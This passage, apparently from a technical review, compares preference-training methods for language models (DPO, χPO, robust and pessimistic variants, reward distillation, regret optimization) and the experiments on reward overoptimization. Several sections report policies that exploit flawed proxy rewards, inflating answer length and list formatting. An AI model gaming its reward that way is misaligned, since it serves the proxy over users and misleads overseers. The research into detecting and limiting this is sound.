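The next table gives the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen user prefers the policy's response, with β = 0.5 throughout.

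| Method | Probability of first response | Matches if 90% still prefer it | Matches if only 30% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.8 | 89.0 | 30.5 |
| χPO | 93.4 | 84.8 | 32.6 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 94.5 | 85.6 | 32.2 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 59.9 | 57.9 | 46.1 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DPO trained on the later users' votes | 15.5 | 22.4 | 63.8 |

At the tested radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO does about as well as χPO under both sets of preferences. Its adversary is even weaker when annotators agree more. If 99% of them preferred the first response, lowering that share to 30% would take a radius of 48. A robust method therefore protects against a preference shift only if its ambiguity set is large enough to include it.

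### The price of robustness

Compared with DPO, the policy that stays at the reference loses 39 percentage points if preferences don't change and gains 19.5 if they do. It does better than DPO on average only if the probability of a change is above two thirds. At two thirds, the expected share of users who prefer the first response is 50%.

But if the change were that likely, always giving the second response would be better still. The average number of matches is highest when the policy always gives the same response, except at the break-even point, where every policy does equally well. The reason to stay at 50% is that it has the best worst-case result. Any policy that gives the first response more often does worse if preferences change, and any policy that gives it less often does worse if they don't.

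The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave the first response 90% of the time, a zero margin would keep that rate, and after the change only 34% of responses would match users' preferences. Training for the worst case can stop the annotators' votes from moving the policy further in the wrong direction, but it doesn't correct a reference policy that already favors the less popular response.

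Knowing the direction of the change would be more useful than a larger radius. In their 2024 review, Blanchet and colleagues recommend using such side information to make robust methods less conservative. If developers expected between 30% and 40% of future users to prefer the first response, they could limit the adversary to that range. A model trained for the worst case in that range would give the first response 31% of the time, and if the true share were 30%, 58% of its responses would match users' preferences. Developers would need evidence about future users, such as a small survey, to justify the range.

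### What the proofs assume

The guarantee for χPO rules out external shift by definition. Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward over the prompts that produced the data, and they judge the policy by the same reward that generated the labels. More data can bring χPO closer to the best well-covered policy for the annotators, but the theorem doesn't apply to users with a different reward.

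The theory of Xu and colleagues allows the distribution to change but assumes good coverage throughout the ambiguity set, meaning that the features of the two responses in a pair vary by at least λ in every direction. Their bound on the squared error in the policy's parameters is proportional to 1/(λ√n). Halving λ therefore requires four times as much data for the same bound, and when λ = 0 the bound guarantees nothing.

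A larger ambiguity set makes this assumption harder to meet. In the four-response example, each rare response has a probability of 5%, so about 19% of pairs contain at least one. If the KL radius is at least 0.21, the ambiguity set includes a distribution with none of these pairs, and under that distribution the data do not vary in the direction that separates the two rare responses. If each rare response had a probability of only 0.1%, a radius of 0.004 would be enough. The proof therefore does not cover the case where pessimism is most needed.

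The two cases show that each method can fail when an assumption in its proof doesn't hold. KLDPO can't distinguish the two candidates when coverage is missing, and χPO still favors the annotators' choice when preferences change. The proofs alone don't establish these failures, since methods often work outside the conditions of their theorems.

### Double pessimism

Developers usually face both problems, so the natural next step is to combine the two kinds of caution. In their 2023 paper on double pessimism, Blanchet and colleagues do this for agents that act over many steps in an environment they know only from a fixed dataset. Their algorithm first collects every model of the environment that fits the recorded transitions well enough. It then gives each policy the value

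minimum over models P that fit the data, minimum over environments P′ near P, of the policy's reward in P′,

and chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

Taking the minimum over plausible models and then over the environments close to each one is equivalent to taking a single minimum over every environment close to any plausible model. The distinction still matters because the set of plausible models is a confidence set that shrinks as the dataset grows, while the range of environments around each model has a fixed radius.

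The coverage requirement also combines the two. The data must cover the situations and actions that the best robust policy would encounter in every environment near the true one. The paper measures this with a coefficient C\*, which has the same form as C(μ) but takes the largest value over those environments. The learned policy then falls short of the best robust policy, in worst-case reward, by at most

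√C\* × (total model error),

where the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) for all the types of environment the paper analyzes. Ordinary pessimism needs coverage only in the original environment, but double pessimism still doesn't require the data to cover every possible policy. With KL ambiguity sets, the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With total variation there is no such factor.

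The theorem doesn't transfer directly to preference data because it treats the reward as known, whereas the reward is the main unknown in preference training. The theorem makes this assumption because learning how an environment behaves is usually harder than learning the reward. It also assumes that only the environment's behavior can change. Developers could still use its structure by valuing a policy by its worst result over all rewards that fit the comparisons, and then over all prompts and preferences near those of the annotators. They would again measure each reward as a gain over the reference policy.

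A single vote share shows how the two margins add up. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer an answer. The inner step subtracts two standard errors, and the outer step lets DPO-PRO's adversary act with ρ = 0.1:

| Votes | Observed share | After allowing for sampling error | After also allowing for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 60.8% | 45.4% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 69.1% | 54.5% |

With 100 votes, the confidence interval for the answer's win rate includes 50%, so the policy stays at the reference. With 10,000 votes, the policy can favor the answer slightly. The additional votes remove most of the deduction for pessimism but hardly affect the deduction for distributional robustness.

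The coverage requirement also transfers, and it can greatly increase the amount of data needed. If the ambiguity set allows legal questions to rise from 1% of prompts to half, as in an earlier example, the bound above requires about 25 times as much data as it would without the shift, even if the data cover the responses to each prompt perfectly.

Blanchet and colleagues mainly let the adversary choose a separate change for each combination of situation and action, which makes it possible to calculate the worst case one step at a time. Preference training for a chatbot that answers a single prompt has no later steps to calculate, so developers could instead require the adversary to choose one group of users for the whole policy. This is less conservative than letting it choose the worst group for each response.

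Mandal and colleagues' robust policy step combines a worst case over prompts with a KL penalty. Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL term would protect more strongly against reward errors on rare responses while keeping the protection against prompt shift. It would still not protect against preference shift, because the learned reward stays the same for every distribution of prompts.

### Corrupted and private labels

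Another combination adds protection against bad labels to χPO. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, assume that each label comes from the true preference distribution with probability 1 − α and from an arbitrary source with probability α, where α is at most one half. Their method keeps χPO's rule for converting rewards into probabilities but replaces the logarithmic loss with

(predicted probability − label)²,

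where the label is 1 or 0. This loss never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If a model gives a 99.99% probability to the response that a wrong label rejects, the logarithmic loss is 9.2 and the squared loss is 1.0.

The squared loss also reduces the influence of such labels on training. When the policy favors the rejected response by three points, the slope of the loss is 0.95 under DPO and 0.09 under the squared loss. Dr. DPO also reduces their influence, while KLDPO increases it. With unlimited clean labels, the squared and logarithmic losses lead to the same predictions, because each is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true share of votes.

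Zhou and colleagues also cover labels that developers randomize on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. With their privacy parameter ε set to 1, the system keeps each label with a probability of 73% and flips it otherwise. This turns a 90% preference into a recorded majority of 68%. Since the flip rate is known, the method can undo the effect on average by writing labels as +1 and −1 and multiplying them by

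c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is about 2.2 here. The correction restores the 90% but makes the estimate noisier.

If corruption happens before the privacy step, the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy μ by at most a constant times

√C(μ) × (c × √(1/n) + √α),

leaving out factors for the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't. Before the other factors, 1% corruption contributes 0.1 and 4% contributes 0.2. Zhou and colleagues believe that a better analysis could make this contribution proportional to α for their type of corruption.

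The order of the two steps also affects the bound. If someone corrupts the labels after the privacy step, the method multiplies the bad labels by c along with the good ones. The corruption term becomes √(αc), which is 47% larger in this example. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that corruption after the privacy step is worse, although similar results for simpler problems suggest that it is.

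### Corruption is not preference shift

Square χPO would not solve the second case. If the true share is 30% and half of all labels come from a source that always chooses the first response, the recorded share is only 65%. A recorded share of 90% would require a corruption rate of about 86%, beyond the method's limit of 50%. The labels also accurately record what the annotators wanted, and no correction can recover the later users' preferences from them.

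The 2024 review by Blanchet and colleagues explains the difference by timing. Corruption happens before the learner decides, and a shift happens after. A learner facing corruption can therefore try to undo it, with some optimism, by looking for a plausible clean dataset that a good model fits well. A learner facing a shift has to prepare for the worst data that may follow. The first approach takes a minimum over possible datasets and the second takes a maximum, which is also how Dr. DPO and KLDPO differ.

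The two approaches can move the reward difference inferred from the same votes in opposite directions. For the 66% majority in the earlier examples, correcting for a known flip rate of 30% raises it from 0.7 to 2.2 points, while DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 lowers it to 0.04.

When the training data is corrupted and the distribution may also shift, one solution is to correct the data first and then prepare for the shift. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) do this for linear models in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*. They assume that an adversary has inspected the training records and replaced a fraction ε of them with arbitrary ones. Their Wasserstein ambiguity set is centered on the clean distribution behind the data. Centering it on the corrupted records would protect performance on the adversary's additions as if they came from possible future users.

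The algorithm first rewrites the worst case as a penalty on the model's weights. It then repeatedly estimates the averages it needs from the corrupted records, using a method that a small fraction of extreme records can't distort much. The error in the worst-case loss is proportional to √ε. The problem reduces to ordinary distributionally robust training when there is no corruption, and to ordinary learning from corrupted data when there is no shift. Li and colleagues point out that many earlier combinations fail to reduce this way in at least one of the two cases.

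The Bradley-Terry loss has the shape that their theorem requires, so the method could in principle train a linear reward model on fixed embeddings and protect its predictions on shifted comparisons, even if some training records were corrupt. But the theorem assumes that the model doesn't influence which inputs it receives. Training a policy against the reward model violates that assumption because it pushes the policy toward responses that the model overrates, so the policy would still need a pessimistic penalty.

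## What experiments show about overoptimization

The theory of the two kinds of caution makes predictions that a single experiment could test. It would vary the coverage of the data and the preferences of the users separately, and train an ordinary, a pessimistic, a robust and a combined method under each condition:

| | Users agree with the annotators | Users want something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Data cover the responses well** | Neither kind of caution should help much | Only robustness should help |
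| **Data miss some responses** | Only pessimism should help | Only the combination should handle both problems |

Researchers could build this experiment with two gold rewards, one for annotators, which would label the training pairs, and one for users. To create poor coverage, they could, for example, replace nearly all the pairs that contain a list with other pairs, keeping the number of comparisons the same. Scoring each trained policy's own answers with both gold rewards would then measure reward error and preference shift separately. To keep the learned reward on the same scale as the two gold rewards, the researchers would have to draw the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which Gao and colleagues did not do.

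An experiment would also have to vary coverage independently of the policy's distance from the initial model. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) argues that statistical error can lead training to favor bad responses with little data, even when DPO, IPO (a related method) or χPO keeps the policy close to that model.

No published study appears to use this two-by-two design as of December 2026. The tests of KLDPO, WDPO and TPO changed the prompts or preferences, while the language-model tests of χPO and PEPO changed neither. This gap is easy to miss because of the shared vocabulary. For example, Sahu and Wells present distributional robustness as a natural solution to overoptimization, but their tests are evidence about external shift.

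### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a margin-based ranking loss, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It found overoptimization consistently across methods, model sizes and limits on KL divergence. Barla and colleagues point out that DPO relies on its learned reward as fully as reward-based training does.

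Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) identify another cause in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If each pair is labeled once and no response appears in more than one pair, DPO's loss is lowest when every rejected response has zero probability, no matter how unlikely the chosen responses become. Changing β affects only how fast training approaches this result.

DPO can make a chosen response rarer, as in a toy model that draws each word independently. Suppose the model's vocabulary has four equally likely words, and annotators prefer "very good food" to "very bad food". Since "very" and "food" appear in both answers, DPO makes "good" more likely and "bad" less likely. By the time the chosen answer is 400 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, while the probability of "good good good" has risen from 1.6% to 75%.

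Stopping early only partly helps. The chosen answer loses probability faster when it is similar to the rejected one, so stopping early enough for those pairs leaves the model undertrained on others.

### Distilling reward models from biased data

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train an ordinary reward model and then fit the policy to its scores by least squares, so that for each pair

β log(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) ≈ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂).

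Distillation trains the policy to fit the differences between a reward model's scores for pairs of responses. DRO-REBEL fits reward differences in a similar way, but distillation uses a fixed set of responses. Because the reward model's scores are finite, the training objective no longer favors pushing any probability to zero. The pairs don't need human labels, so developers can add as many as they like.

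A pessimistic version uses several reward models and minimizes

the smallest fitting error for any of the reward models + γ × KL(π₀, π).

The first term lets the policy match whichever reward model it already fits best. Only the second term adds caution. It reverses the usual order of the two policies and becomes large when the new policy stops giving responses that the reference policy often gives.

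Fisch and colleagues derive this loss from a worst case over the reward models. Like the derivation of DPO with a supervised term, their proof needs a convex set of rewards, and a few separate models don't form one. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and two reward models each favor a different answer. The policy with the best worst case stays at 50–50, but their method chooses a policy that favors one answer.

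Their main experiment used the TL;DR summaries. They trained a reward model on the human comparisons, then used it as the gold reward to relabel every pair. It scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. They measured the gain in gold reward over the policy before preference training.

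When the longer summary won at most half the time, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. DPO with the KL term but no distillation did not outperform the distillation methods.

The selection of pairs in these training sets was biased, but every label agreed with the gold reward, so a flexible reward model would recover the gold reward's preferences if it had enough pairs of every kind. The experiment therefore tested reward error, although Fisch and colleagues describe it as a distribution shift in the annotations.

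The ensemble's success also depended on the researchers knowing what might go wrong. They trained its members on subsets with different length biases, and the policy often matched a member with the opposite bias to the full training set. An ensemble of successive checkpoints of one reward model gave no benefit.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no artificial bias added, the ensemble method did only slightly better than DPO. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons against the initial policy and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons between the two, the ensemble method won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%.

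### Pessimism about learned preferences

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) also studies preference models, which estimate the probability that one response beats another, to allow for preferences that form a cycle. Pessimism can backfire with these models. Suppose response A always beats B, and nobody has compared C with either. In the worst case, A always loses to C, while C ties with itself. The policy with the best worst-case win rate therefore gives A and C half the time each, so half its answers are a response with no data behind it, even though a cautious learner might be expected to choose A.

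Gupta and colleagues avoid this by letting the policy and its imagined rival use only responses that the data cover. For every covered policy μ, they prove that

probability that the learned policy beats μ ≥ ½ − 2√(Cε),

where C measures coverage and ε limits how much plausible preference models can disagree about the data. With C = 2 and ε = 0.001, the learned policy wins at least 41% of the time. Huang and colleagues' impossibility result still holds, because the policy may lose to rivals that the data don't cover.

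The practical method, P3O, trains the policy to beat a slowly updated average of its earlier versions. At the same time, it trains the preference model to lower the policy's win rate, with a penalty for changing the preference model's predictions about responses in the data. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model, much as PET lowers scores that the comparisons leave uncertain.

The researchers tested P3O and PRPO on TL;DR, with a 770-million-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter reward and preference models, and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 8-billion-parameter models throughout. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared the answers with the initial policy's. P3O and PRPO reached a high win rate quickly and kept it, while DPO's fell substantially with longer training. REINFORCE, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, leveled off at a lower win rate.

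The other methods exploited length and list formatting. On the helpfulness task, nearly all of REINFORCE's answers became lists, and they were 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, wrote similarly long answers and used lists in more than half of them. The judge still rated it about as highly as the pessimistic methods. When the researchers instructed the judge to reward brevity as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. This suggests that the judge shared some of the training model's bias toward long answers.

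These tests concern policy-induced shift, with no change in users. They also didn't restrict pessimism to covered responses, because the reference policy was already similar to the data policy. Researchers tested that restriction only in a small simulation with three responses, where they varied how often the third appeared in the data, from never to 20% of the time. When the third response was inferior and very rare, restricted pessimism was a safe choice. When it was good, even a little data could be enough for ordinary training to do well. The simulation varied coverage, one half of the two-by-two design, but kept preferences fixed.

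### Regret in place of value

Caution can also reduce quality, since a KL penalty may exclude good policies such as those that Xu and colleagues found with PET. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that the worst-case value is the wrong goal and propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how far the policy's value falls below that of the best policy for the same reward.

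Their adversary may change the learned rewards of the responses to each prompt by a total of at most δ. Standard distributionally robust optimization maximizes the worst-case value. The adversary then subtracts its whole budget from the response that the policy gives most often, so the objective becomes

average of r̂ − δ × (highest probability of any response).

Under the regret objective, the adversary does the most damage by adding δ to a high-scoring response that the policy rarely gives, which makes that response a missed opportunity. The worst-case regret is

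δ + max over y of [r̂(y) − δ × π(y)] − average of r̂.

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 2:

| Policy | First | Second | Third | True value if the scores are right | True value if the first response is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Best worst-case value | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Best worst-case regret | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.88 | 0.35 |

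The value objective spreads probability evenly across all three responses, including the one with a score of zero, while the regret objective splits most of it between the two high-scoring responses. Favoring high-scoring responses helps only if the scores contain useful information. If the zero-scoring response were the only good one, with a true reward of 1, the even policy would have an expected reward of 0.33 and the regret policy 0.03.

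Wang and colleagues prove that if the true and learned rewards rank the responses in the same order, the regret policy has at least as high a true value as the standard robust policy for the same δ. But in that case no caution is needed, because always giving the response with the highest learned reward would be at least as good. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the learned ranking is wrong, which is when overoptimization occurs.

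For training, they replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Each response's reward becomes

r̂(y) + δ × s(y), with s(y) proportional to exp((r̂(y) − δ × π(y))/τ),

where τ controls the smoothing and the values of s sum to one. This adds a bonus for responses that score well but that the policy still rarely gives. A pessimistic method would instead subtract from a response with little evidence. Here the protection comes from keeping several high-scoring responses in use, so that a single overrated one can't take over. The budget δ doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data. In the full method, however, it grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model.

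Wang and colleagues use their bonus with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, here 16. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and shifts probability toward responses with high results. They add the bonus before this calculation.

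### A benchmark of nine methods

Wang and colleagues compared nine methods in a gold-reward experiment. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. Most methods used a 184-million-parameter proxy reward model, fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. No method had an explicit KL penalty, and each result averages five training runs.

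The comparison included PPO, GRPO, two ensembles, BSPO and InfoRM. BSPO penalizes tokens that are very unlikely under a model of the preference data, and InfoRM adds a penalty based on a compressed representation of each response. The table shows each method at its highest gold reward. Rewards are gains over the initial model.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL from initial model |
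|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smoothed bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Standard robust optimization | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

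Standard robust optimization did worse than GRPO and PPO, which had no protection against reward errors. The formula for its objective suggests that this is because the penalty depends only on the probability of the most common response, so it discourages a good response as strongly as an overrated one. The method moved about as far from the initial model as the best regret method but gained little more than half as much gold reward, so staying too close to the initial model doesn't explain the poor result.

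The benchmark tested robustness to reward error. The adversary changed rewards but not prompts, training and test prompts came from the same source, and the gold reward stayed the same. This result is therefore not evidence against robustness to external shift. KLDPO and Mandal and colleagues' prompt reweighting use different adversaries and are designed for changes that this experiment didn't include.

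The evidence for regret itself is also weaker than the main result suggests. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response in each group, beat standard robust optimization but not GRPO. The method ranked first only with a smoothed bonus and a growing budget, while the standard robust method had a fixed budget. Wang and colleagues chose these settings after trying 20 combinations of budget growth and smoothing for this version alone.

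The ensembles were also at a disadvantage because their five members were small language models trained only on the pairs labeled by the gold model, whereas the single proxy had already been trained as a reward model. The ensembles' low scores may be due more to their weaker members than to how the researchers combined them.

Two further experiments varied the proxy's quality. Overoptimization was stronger and the methods differed more when the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs. The methods' gold rewards were close together when a larger proxy agreed on 95.2%. Caution thus mattered less when the reward model was more accurate, as the theory of reward error predicts. Neither experiment isolates the effect of coverage, because these proxies also differed in size or training.

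### Obstacles to comparing the studies

Methods can't be ranked across studies that use different gold rewards. The 1.43 points in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are on one reward model's scale and can't be converted into a win rate judged by Gemini. Even within the benchmark, the gap between proxy and gold reward is hard to interpret because the two reward models use different scales. A judge may also share the proxy's mistakes, as the helpfulness results for Nash-EMA suggest.

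Early stopping can hide the benefit of caution. A peak gold reward assumes that training stopped at the best possible moment, but finding that moment requires the gold reward, which developers lack in practice. If one method peaks at 1.2 and then falls to zero, while another reaches 1.2 and stays there, both get the same score. χPO's clearest advantage on TL;DR was that it degraded less when trained too long, and a table of peaks would hide most of that advantage. Gupta and colleagues' training curves show more of this effect, but their direct comparisons between methods also use each method's best checkpoint.

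Tuning also affects the comparison. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β for every DPO variant and seven values of the corresponding setting for IPO, which is fairly even, but their ensemble also required five additional reward models and a guess about the source of bias. Wang and colleagues never trained the policy directly on the gold model's scores, but they used that model to help tune their method, so a developer would need a comparably reliable judge to find the same settings.

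These results may not generalize to larger models. The policies with known sizes in these studies had between half a billion and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models in 2026. Larger models may make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses, or be better at finding the mistakes that remain.

Small models make the missing experiment feasible. Wang and colleagues' main comparison took 45 training runs, and their standard setup used two workstation graphics processors per run. Testing four methods under the four conditions of the two-by-two design, with five runs per combination, would take 80 runs plus tuning. Researchers could choose the settings using only the annotators' gold reward, and report the score at a fixed amount of training as well as the peak score.
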